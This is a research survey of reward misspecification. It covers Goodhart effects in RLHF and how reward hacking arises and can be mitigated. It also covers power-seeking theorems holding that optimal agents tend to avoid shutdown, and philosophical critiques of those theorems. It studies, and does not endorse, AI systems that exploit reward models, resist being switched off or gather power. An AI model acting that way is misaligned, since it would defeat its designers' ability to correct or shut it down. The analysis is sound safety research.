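| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
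| 100 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0 | −3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 | −4.9 |

The expected outcome of maximising a random reward stays at 0 as the agent's options multiply. The loss relative to the best attainable outcome rises from 1.5 to 4.9 standard deviations only because the best attainable outcome improves, so the rise does not mean that more powerful optimisation makes a random goal more dangerous. An agent with a random reward is indifferent to the designer rather than opposed, and it ends up among the designer's worst 1% of outcomes exactly as often as among the best 1%. Only for the agent with the reversed vector does the expected outcome get worse as its options multiply.

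Indifference can still lead to disaster if good outcomes are rare, as in the first version of the world with 100 end states. The harm then comes from their rarity, and we can explain it without using the angle between the vectors.

Orthogonality does not even guarantee the average-value result. Suppose the designer values four outcomes at −4, −2, 3 and 3, and the agent scores them 5, −7, 1 and 1. Both vectors have a mean of 0, and their inner product is −20 + 14 + 3 + 3 = 0, so they are exactly orthogonal. Yet the agent picks the first outcome, which is the worst of the four for the designer. If all the designer's values had the opposite sign, the vectors would still be orthogonal, but the agent would pick the best outcome. The average-value result follows from the symmetry of the draw, which makes these good and bad cases cancel out on average.

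A correlation close to 1 doesn't guarantee a good result either, because a single trap like the one among 100 end states hardly lowers the correlation. If an agent copies the designer's normally distributed values for 10,000 outcomes, except that it scores the worst one as 10, the agent picks that worst outcome even though the correlation is still 0.99.

### Partial correlation

Most reward functions that people write or train have some relation to what those people want. Suppose the agent's score and the designer's value both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. An outcome with score m has an expected value of ρm to the designer. If the agent picks the highest-scoring of N outcomes, the expected value to the designer is ρ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

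Maximising a reward function over a million outcomes raises the designer's expected value by about 2.4 standard deviations if the function's correlation with the designer's values is 0.5, and by about 0.5 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.1. A random reward function typically has a correlation of around 0.001, positive or negative, which shifts the designer's expected value by about 0.005 standard deviations. This shift gets smaller as the number of outcomes N grows, because the typical correlation shrinks like 1/√N, while the expected maximum reward grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N).

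If a proxy reward has a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with the designer's values, choosing from a million outcomes instead of ten raises the designer's expected gain from 0.8 to 2.4. In this model, more optimisation of an imperfect but positively correlated proxy always increases the expected gain. This result depends on the assumption that both the values and the errors are normally distributed.

### Heavy-tailed errors

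An agent's score for an outcome can be written as U = V + X, where V is the designer's value and X is an error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens to V when an agent accepts only outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold, and that threshold rises without limit. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. Normal distributions have light tails.

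Suppose first that the error is independent of V. If its tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the expected value of V rises without limit as the score rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value of V falls back to the average it would have without selection for high scores. In that case, a very high score almost always comes from a single enormous error rather than a good outcome, and the error gives no information about V.

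A high correlation doesn't prevent this. Suppose a million outcomes have normally distributed values, and the correlation between value and score is 0.9. If the errors are also normal, the agent's choice is worth about 4.4 standard deviations to the designer. Suppose the errors instead follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, scaled to keep the correlation at 0.9. The largest error is then typically around 30 standard deviations of the designer's values, while the best outcome is worth only about 5. The agent's choice is worth about 0.1 standard deviations on average, hardly better than a random reward function would achieve.

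Kwa and colleagues call this collapse "catastrophic Goodhart", by which they mean only that optimising the proxy leaves the designer no better off than not optimising.

The theory was developed for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to score highly on it. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they add a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

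With heavy tails, an agent can get an enormous reward while incurring only a tiny penalty. Suppose the original model's outputs exceed a reward of t with probability 1/t³. For t = 10,000, that is one in a trillion. A new policy could produce such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before, which would add at least 10 to its average reward. The penalty would be about 0.001 × ln(0.001/10^(−12)), or 0.02 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the penalty for the same change would be about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the average reward can rise without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the designer's values are light-tailed, a policy that differs so little from the original can hardly be better by the designer's standards.

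Whether this happens in practice depends on the tails of actual reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

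They also searched for token sequences to which Starling gave unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The exploit in the theory, by contrast, gains a lot of reward with little KL divergence. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out heavy tails at higher rewards.

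### Errors that depend on the goal

If every outcome's error comes from the same distribution, independently of the outcome's value, the agent cannot do worse than average in expectation, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. Making an outcome better for the designer without changing its error can only raise its score, so a better outcome is always at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one. Heavy tails can still prevent a correlation between the reward and the designer's values from improving the outcome.

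*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In one weak case, the goal is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution. If the mean error is 0.1, the expected value of the goal rises to about 0.90 as selection gets stricter, then stays there. The strong form appears when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In that case, higher scores among the highest-scoring options go with lower values of the goal.

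For such thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a fraction of candidates smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, may backfire. By this rule, the limit is the top 49% with a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% with 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 leaves the score informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. But as long as errors are independent of the goal, even the strong form only gives up gains that a less selective agent would have kept.

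Selection can push the expected goal below its average only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its extreme values are most common where the goal is very negative, so an agent looking for extreme scores finds them among terrible outcomes. As the selection gets stricter, the expected goal falls towards minus infinity.

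Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence and define four outcomes of optimising a proxy:

| Form of Goodhart's law | Correlation between score and goal among top scorers | Expected goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
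| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

In the benign form, a measure can stop being informative without doing any harm. This occurs when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, whatever their correlation. The top candidates are all very good, but their scores are too close together to help much in ranking them. A random reward function falls under the weak form, since maximising it leaves the expected goal at its average.

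In their strong case, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly in outcomes where the goal is close to zero. When the probability of an error above m is 1/m², raising the threshold tenfold cuts the expected goal by a factor of about a hundred. When it is 1/m³, which makes large errors rarer, the expected goal falls by a factor of about a thousand. Lighter tails do more damage in this construction because a given large error indicates an even lower goal, whereas with independent errors heavier tails are worse.

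A simpler form of dependence is enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that scores outcomes exactly, except those within one standard deviation of the average. These get a normal error with mean zero and twice the standard deviation of the designer's values. The highest scores then go to mediocre outcomes with lucky errors. The paper gives the limit of the designer's expected value as 0, but it is 1, because the better of the mediocre outcomes keep a slight advantage. Either way, the expected value levels off at a modest value, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it would rise without limit.

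Something similar may explain why too much optimisation in RLHF makes outcomes worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising hard against a reward model eventually lowers true performance. Independent light-tailed errors could not cause this decline, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors tend to have features people dislike. A proxy that omits something the designer cares about can easily produce such errors.

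A correlation also depends on which situations are counted. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures it under the behaviour of a base policy, because people choose proxies that seem right for behaviour they have seen. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy did. To prevent this, it suggests penalising differences between the new policy's occupancy measure and the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a form of the penalty whose strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation under the base policy. The penalty is at 44% of its full strength when r = 0.9 and more than 99% when r = 0.1, so an agent with a nearly uncorrelated reward function should stay close to the base policy.

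### Why some policies are likelier than others

In a Markov decision process, maximising a reward function leads to the corner of the set of achievable occupancy measures that lies furthest in the direction of the reward vector. When that vector is random, some corners are more likely to be optimal than others, so the designer's expected outcome is no longer a simple average over the corners.

In a triangle, each corner lies furthest out for a range of directions equal to 180° minus the angle at that corner, so its probability is that range divided by 360°. Sharper corners are therefore more likely to be optimal. In the house with a hall, a garden and a cellar, the triangle happens to be equilateral, so each policy is optimal a third of the time. The designer expects (5 + 0.5 + 9.5)/3 = 5, the same as if the robot had stayed in the hall.

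Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a three-state world with a much less regular triangle. The "common state" is worth 0 to the designer, the "instrumental goal" −1 and the "terminal goal" a large number M. At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, from which it always returns to the common state. The designer cares about the long-run average reward per step.

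If M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends 15 steps in the common state for every step in each of the other two, so the designer gets (−1 + 20)/17 ≈ 1.12 per step.

| Policy | Share of time in the common, instrumental and terminal states | Designer's average reward | Angle at the corner | Chance under a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 30° | 42% |
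| Go to the instrumental goal and stay | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 3° | 49% |
| Always move on | 0.88, 0.06, 0.06 | 1.12 | 147° | 9% |

If the three policies were equally likely, the designer's expected reward would be 0.04. With the actual probabilities it is −0.39, clearly worse than if the agent stayed in the common state and did nothing. The agent is still indifferent to the designer, but the structure of the environment makes one bad policy optimal for many reward functions. An agent can spend all its time at the instrumental goal but at most one step in 17 at the terminal goal, so the terminal goal is worth pursuing only if it gives much more reward per step.

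A different environment could just as well make a good policy optimal for a large share of reward functions. In general, the expected occupancy measure under a random direction is the average of the corners, weighted by the probability that each is optimal. This average is called the Steiner point. It lies inside the set, so the designer's expected return is between the worst and best attainable (unless all policies are equally good). The expected return need not be halfway between them, and in this world it is 29% of the way up from the worst.

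### From the designer's reward to a random one

The angle between reward vectors also has to be measured more carefully in an MDP. Karwowski and colleagues first remove every part of a reward vector that adds the same amount to every policy's return, such as a constant. If rewards depend on both the state and the action, an environment with S states and A actions has S × A reward entries, but its occupancy measures vary in at most S × (A − 1) dimensions. With 100 states and 5 actions, at most 400 of the 500 dimensions remain. The angle between the remaining parts, which they call the projected angle, is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

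To test proxies between a perfect one and a random one, they generated many small environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to fall off, trees, and MDPs with up to 512 states and random transition probabilities. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, treated the first as the designer's, and mixed in more and more of the second to make ten proxies. They then increased the optimisation pressure on each proxy in steps, from nearly random to nearly optimal behaviour, and recorded the designer's return at every step.

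The designer's return rose at first and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. Larger angles were weakly correlated with larger drops. In follow-up experiments the correlation was 0.29, so the angle explained about 8% of the variation. The number of states made no significant difference, and agents that gave more weight to distant rewards had slightly larger drops. These results show that a drop is common but not inevitable, though the 19.3% is not an estimate for real systems because the experiments used toy environments with artificial reward functions.

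Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with the flat-sided solid formed by the occupancy measures. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the designer's return if the proxy is less than 90° from the designer's reward vector. Eventually the policy reaches a wall and has to move along it, in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the designer's return. Each further wall changes the direction again, and the risk grows as the policy approaches the proxy's optimum. A small angle between the proxy and the designer's reward vector makes a fall in the designer's return less likely but does not rule it out.

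This suggests stopping training early. Given an upper bound θ (theta) on the angle between the proxy and the designer's reward, Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that ends training once the proxy's return rises too slowly per unit of distance, with a cut-off proportional to sin θ. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in the designer's reward. Stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule ends training as soon as return could start to fall under any reward function within θ of the proxy. If the proxy is at exactly 90° to the designer's reward, training stops at the first wall, by which point the designer has neither gained nor lost anything.

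### A small angle with the worst result

In the three-state world, even a very small angle between the agent's reward vector and the designer's can lead to the worst result. If the designer's vector is (0, −1, 20) and the agent's differs only in giving the instrumental goal a reward of 1.5, the two have a correlation of 0.994 and an angle of about 6°. The agent's own reward averages 1.5 per step if it stays at the instrumental goal, but only (1.5 + 20)/17 = 1.26 if it always moves on. It therefore stays, and the designer gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average. A random reward function would give the designer a better expected result, −0.39.

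The guarantee for small errors from the debate on fragility still holds here, but it doesn't help. One entry is off by 2.5, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 5 per step, while the best and worst policies differ by only 2.12. The angle is small because the terminal goal's reward of 20 dominates both vectors. But the agent can visit that state only rarely, so its reward matters much less in the choice between policies.

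Marklund and colleagues argue that errors like this one are likely when an AI system learns a reward function from human choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike sweet food, or may hate vegetables and want to be healthy. People often choose a state for what it leads to, but a common method of reward learning assumes that they choose it for the reward it gives directly. In the simplest version of their model, people compare two next steps and consider all the reward they expect afterwards. The learned reward function then gives the long-term value of each state instead of its reward.

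In the three-state world, an agent that makes this mistake and treats long-term values as rewards will stay at the instrumental goal for ever. Reaching the instrumental goal takes the agent most of the way to the terminal goal, so its long-term value is about 16.8 above that of the common state, compared with 18.9 for the terminal goal. The agent can get stuck even if it is only partly mistaken. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, this happens as soon as its reward function is a mixture of about 13% long-term value and 87% true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any share of long-term value, however small, leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

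The theorem covers only this environment, but the paper predicts the same problem wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable stepping stone is easy to stay at but unrewarding in itself. One of its examples comes from experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

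## Most reward functions in an MDP favour keeping options open

In the three-state world, a random reward function often led to a bad result because one bad policy was optimal for so many reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, behaviour that keeps the agent's options open is optimal for many reward functions. Their main example is avoiding shutdown. Bostrom and others had argued informally that some means are useful for most final goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into theorems about MDPs.

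### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For an agent in state s, their measure is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function drawn from a stated distribution. V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the highest return any policy starting in s can get under R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over draws of R. Future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

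In the house with a hall, a garden and a cellar, suppose each state gets an independent score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in the garden has to stay there, so the garden's POWER is the average score, 1/2. An agent in the hall can spend all later steps in whichever of the three states scores highest. The highest of n such scores averages n/(n + 1), so the hall's POWER is 3/4.

POWER also depends on how easily the agent can use its options. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or move to one other state, which it must leave on the next step. If the other state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every second step. At γ = 0.9 the agent's POWER is 0.59, compared with 0.67 if it could remain in either state.

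POWER also depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution contains only the reward function that gives the cellar 1 and everything else 0, the cellar has a POWER of 1 and the garden a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues count permutations so that their results don't depend on one chosen distribution.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

An orbit collects all the permuted versions of a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. Suppose the game can end in three ways, with death, a cherry or an apple, and the scores are 10, 5 and 0. The orbit has six members:

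| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is optimal for four of the six. "Most" reward functions favour one outcome over another only if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. Ties count for neither side. With scores of 1, 1 and 0, for example, the orbit has only three members. Survival is strictly better under one of them, and death ties with one of the fruits under the other two. Individual reward functions can still favour death, but in no orbit do they outnumber those that favour survival.

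Distributions over reward functions also have orbits. If the scores are drawn independently from the same distribution, the orbit has only one member, so a claim that holds for "most" distributions in the orbit holds for that member.

### The theorems and their conditions

Turner and colleagues prove one result for every discount rate from 0 to 1. It compares two actions, say left and right, that an agent can take in some state. For most reward functions (in the sense just defined), going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left if two conditions hold:

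- The paths open to the agent after going right include a relabelled copy of all the paths open to it after going left. The relabelling has to work by swapping pairs of states.
- From its current state, the agent can reach the states on the left only by going left now, and those on the right only by going right now.

If going right also opens a path that has no counterpart on the left and is best for some reward function, the reverse claim is false, so going right has an advantage.

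Turner and colleagues say these symmetries are hard to satisfy. The timing has to match as well as the number of options. Suppose going left leads straight to a state the agent can never leave, while going right leads through a corridor, where it can't stop, to 99 such states. Every path on the right includes a step in the corridor, so none is a copy of the path on the left, and the result doesn't apply.

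Their main theorem avoids the timing problem by setting γ to 1. The agent then maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the pattern it finally settles into matters, such as staying in one state or repeating a loop. Suppose one set of these patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and the two sets share no states with any other pattern worth choosing. Then, for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the smaller one.

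So if an agent can settle in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions favour settling in a different one. The agent may still pass through the first state on its way. But MDPs often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so the agent can't pass through it to reach another. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

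The simplest case has a short proof. Choosing "off" leads to state O, choosing "on" leads to a choice between states A and B, and the agent remains for ever in whichever state it enters. If a reward function scores O strictly highest, swapping the scores of O and A produces one that scores A strictly highest, so its optimal policy is to stay on. Repeating the swap restores the original, so the swap can't turn two different reward functions into the same one. Within an orbit, each reward function that favours off therefore has its own partner that favours on, so at least as many favour on as favour off.

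Swapping O with B gives each of them a second partner. The two partners differ, because A scores highest in one and B in the other, so at least twice as many members favour staying on. With 99 states on that side, the ratio is at least 99 to 1. Turner and colleagues proved only the one-to-one version in general. Turner and Tadepalli proved that n copies give a ratio of at least n to 1, so at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit favours the larger side or is indifferent.

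An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, Turner and colleagues compare a route to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a route to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When scores are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the route to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time. That route lets the agent reach everything the other one does and more, but it is a detour for most reward functions.

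### An off switch in the world with 100 end states

If the world with 100 end states has an off switch, being switched off at the start leads only to the status quo, while staying on lets the agent choose among the other 99 end states. With independent uniform scores, POWER is 0.5 after switching off and 0.99 after staying on. A random reward function favours being switched off only if the status quo scores highest, which has probability 1/100.

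The off switch leaves the designer's expected value unchanged, because the agent still chooses among the same 100 end states with equal probability. The average is still 0.056 if five of them are worth 1 to the designer and 0.706 if 70 are. But the switch makes it easy to see that the environment determines which end states enter the average, and that the status quo counts only once, however many alternatives the agent has.

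Suppose a less capable agent can reach only some of the other 99 end states, picked at random:

| End states open to the agent if it stays on | Chance it prefers being switched off | Designer's expected value if 5 states are worth 1 | Designer's expected value if 70 states are worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.325 | 0.654 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.105 | 0.696 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.056 | 0.706 |

Extra options change the designer's expected value here, unlike in the single choice with normally distributed values, because they make the agent less likely to choose the status quo. The expected value moves from 0.6 towards the average of the alternatives, a large loss for one designer and a gain for the other. In both cases, the agent becomes equally likely to avoid being switched off.

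The agent's patience also matters. Suppose an agent that stays on must spend one step in a corridor with its own random score before it can enter one of the 99 end states. Being switched off then gives an average reward per step equal to the status quo's score. Staying on gives (1 − γ) times the corridor's score plus γ times the best of the 99 scores, which averages 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.99γ. Since the status quo's score is uniform between 0 and 1, the agent prefers being switched off with probability 0.5 − 0.49γ. This is 25.5% at γ = 0.5 and 5.9% at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 1% as γ approaches 1. If only five end states are worth 1 to the designer, the end state reached by an agent with γ = 0.5 is worth 0.19 to the designer on average, more than three times as much as with a very patient agent.

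### From keeping options open to harm

The theorems include nothing about the designer's values, so concluding that the result is harmful requires a further premise connecting the agent's options to the designer's losses. If a fraction q of the 99 end states would ruin the designer, the chance of ruin is 0.99q. The 0.99 follows from the structure of the environment, but q has to be assumed or estimated separately.

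Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), fills the gap with a claim about scarcity. Resources are limited, so agents that seek them for misspecified goals will compete with people and take what people need. The debate about complexity of value relied on a similar premise. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. Their model has only one agent, so it can't represent another agent losing power.

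The theorems also cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. Few real tasks are fully observable, and trained policies are rarely optimal. And the theorems count permutations without weighting them by probability. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replaces the endless MDP with finite decision trees and utilities over final outcomes.

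### Agents that do not maximise

Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They treat a decision procedure as a function that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of the setting makes the second set more probable whenever the first set was more probable. The counting argument needs only retargetability, and the n-to-1 ratio holds if there are n suitable permutations that never produce the same setting.

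Many procedures qualify. In the *Pac-Man* example, an agent that picks the lowest-scoring outcome also survives under four of the six permutations. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which chooses at random but is exponentially more likely to choose outcomes with higher scores, has a better than even chance of surviving under four permutations. A satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes that score at least 3, is certain to survive under two permutations and has an even chance under the other four. Quantilizers and agents that take the best of a few random options also qualify, but an agent that picks death whatever its setting does not.

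The result holds for so many procedures that it isn't strong evidence of a drive for power. In the world with 100 end states, an agent that picked its end state at random and then planned how to reach it would also stay on 99% of the time. If it instead pressed the on or off button at random, it would be switched off half the time. Turner and Tadepalli also distinguish retargetability over final outcomes from retargetability over single actions, and consider the first more worrying.

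Turner and Tadepalli also analyse *Montezuma's Revenge*, with rewards that depend on the screen the agent sees after 1,000 steps. The agent can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying, so most reward functions favour leaving. But training has to be good enough to find the way out. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the room, so no change of reward could redirect it to other rooms. With an algorithm that explores further, a reward that favours keys over swords may keep the agent in the first room, where there is a key, and swapping the two rewards sends it elsewhere to fetch a sword. They therefore speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable and produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

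Their main counting theorem doesn't require a finite environment, but they don't see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. They also warn in a footnote that training may not produce an agent that optimises its reward function at all.

### Three claims about instrumental convergence

Thorstad argues that none of this supports the usual case for catastrophe. In that case, AI systems with misaligned goals seek power over people, and eventually disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims that the phrase "instrumental convergence" can cover:

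- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as money or power, would help an agent achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money and power, but very few want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but many authors state only the first.

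The step from goal realisation to goal pursuit is easier for the agents in the theorems than in Thorstad's bank example, because an MDP's reward function represents everything the agent cares about, including any scruples. If staying on is the only optimal choice under that function, an optimal agent will stay on.

The question of degree is also different for a maximiser, because it takes any available gain, however small, unless its reward function penalises doing so. A reward function with independent random scores does not systematically penalise states in which people have lost control. A maximiser with such a reward function could therefore engage in catastrophic goal pursuit if gaining control over people would open up many more end states. The theorems don't establish whether it would. Thorstad's distinction still applies fully to agents that have acquired scruples in training.

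### Objections to the orbit model

Thorstad then raises three objections to the theorems themselves. His summary applies the shutdown result to every discount rate, but in the environment he discusses, Turner and colleagues prove it only for γ = 1. None of his objections depends on that broader claim.

**Premise shifting.** Thorstad thinks the theorems don't support the premise that the argument for catastrophe needs, which is that agents are likely to have catastrophic aims. They bear most naturally on whether an agent that already has such aims would resist being switched off. He also doesn't think that a tendency to keep options open shows that agents are likely to have such aims. He cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. And if power just means being in a better position to achieve one's goals, an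 agent may seek power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

But the shutdown result doesn't assume catastrophic aims, since it applies to every orbit, including those of harmless-looking reward functions. It therefore gives a designer who has installed an arbitrary goal some reason to expect trouble correcting it. Losing the ability to switch the agent off can be harmful even if the agent never seeks control over anyone. A defender still needs Turner's premise about limited resources, or something like it, to argue from this to human disempowerment, and Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish that premise.

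A serious threat should survive simple technical fixes, and Thorstad proposes a fix that he calls Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If 990 Dreamland states replaced the status quo in the world with 100 end states, a random reward function would lead the agent into Dreamland with probability 990/1,089, or about 91%.

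Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, the threat has an easy solution. If they would instead see that the dream states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

If an agent's rewards really are independent across states, a defender can accept that it would enter Dreamland. Dreamland would be a practical fix only if designers could make an agent care as much about which sheep it counts as about what happens in the outside world, and designers with that much control over an agent's goals could probably give it better ones. For other agents, a defender can count only the differences that matter to the agent, so that Dreamland counts once and many outside states still count separately. This restores the preference for staying on, but it requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem appealed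 largely because it seemed to need no such knowledge. The same problem arose when a modeller split the status quo into versions that differed by a grain of sand.

Thorstad's example of the old lady illustrates the objection from **motivational inertness**, which he also applies to shutdown. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less shuts itself down, even though most permutations of its scores would make it avoid shutdown.

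Under a draw that treats all states alike, the permuted reward functions are as likely as the original, and the count gives their probabilities. The objection is strong only against predictions about trained systems, and Turner and Tadepalli's work only partly answers it. Training takes a reward function as an input, and with a capable enough method, permuting that input produces a different agent. This shows that someone could make the permuted agents, but not that anyone is likely to. Turner and colleagues claim only that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

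Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the same paper, makes three more objections.

One is *designer neutrality*, which is closely related to motivational inertness. The theorems assume almost nothing about how people design agents, so at most they show that designers should use some judgement. A defender can accept this and treat the theorems as describing the default, which is what would happen if the designers' efforts had no effect on the goal. How far real designers get from that default is a separate question.

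He also describes a *wise fool* problem, which is that the argument for catastrophe concerns agents clever enough to defeat humanity, yet the theorems model them with a simple framework that captures only a small part of human thought. In the theorems, however, the reward function represents what an agent ultimately wants, and the framework doesn't limit how cleverly the agent plans. Turner and Tadepalli's extension also covers any procedure that chooses between outcomes only by their expected utilities. It doesn't cover agents that revise their goals as they reason, or that refuse certain acts whatever the outcome, unless the modeller builds those features into the states and rewards.

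His remaining objection, *amorality*, is that the theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation, although existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. Turner's dissertation answers part of this by separating knowledge from motivation. An AI might correctly predict that people would disapprove of a plan and carry it out anyway, because its objective gives their disapproval no weight. A randomly drawn reward function is such an objective, since nothing in the draw makes it favour what people approve of. The theorems don't model training, so they don't show whether a trained system would have such an objective.

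## Random goals in decision trees

The theorems about MDPs apply to agents that add up or average rewards over time, but many goals do not have that form. For example, an agent might care only whether a certain forest still exists in 2100. Two philosophers have asked what agents with random goals would do if they could value whole outcomes in any way. Both use decision trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and end in final outcomes.

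In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI would have desires, and that without careful design we should treat them as a random draw. He then checks whether such an AI would tend towards the means that Bostrom had called useful for most goals: surviving, preserving one's goals, improving one's own cognition, developing technology and acquiring resources. He finds a tendency only towards preserving goals. He also finds two tendencies that Bostrom did not list, towards options that leave less to chance and options that allow more choices later.

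### How Gallow draws desires

In this model a "world" is a complete way for things to turn out, and the agent's desires give each world a score. The draw has to meet three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected score.
- A world's score is as likely to lie a given distance above that average as the same distance below it.
- The scores of some worlds carry no information about the scores of others.

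For some results, Gallow also assumes that all the scores follow the same normal distribution. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

He also assumes that a description of a world includes which option the agent chose, and he calls decisions modelled this way "grand world" decisions. The model should allow for an agent that loves calculating the digits of π and does not want to stop to seize resources. In a "small world" decision, two options can lead to the same world, so the agent cannot care which of them it took.

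### One-off choices

An agent with a randomly drawn reward function is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more, it is more likely to choose some options than others. If an option could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility averages many independent scores, so it is rarely very high or very low. An option with a certain result more often has the highest or lowest expected utility, and because the agent chooses the highest, it is more likely to choose such an option.

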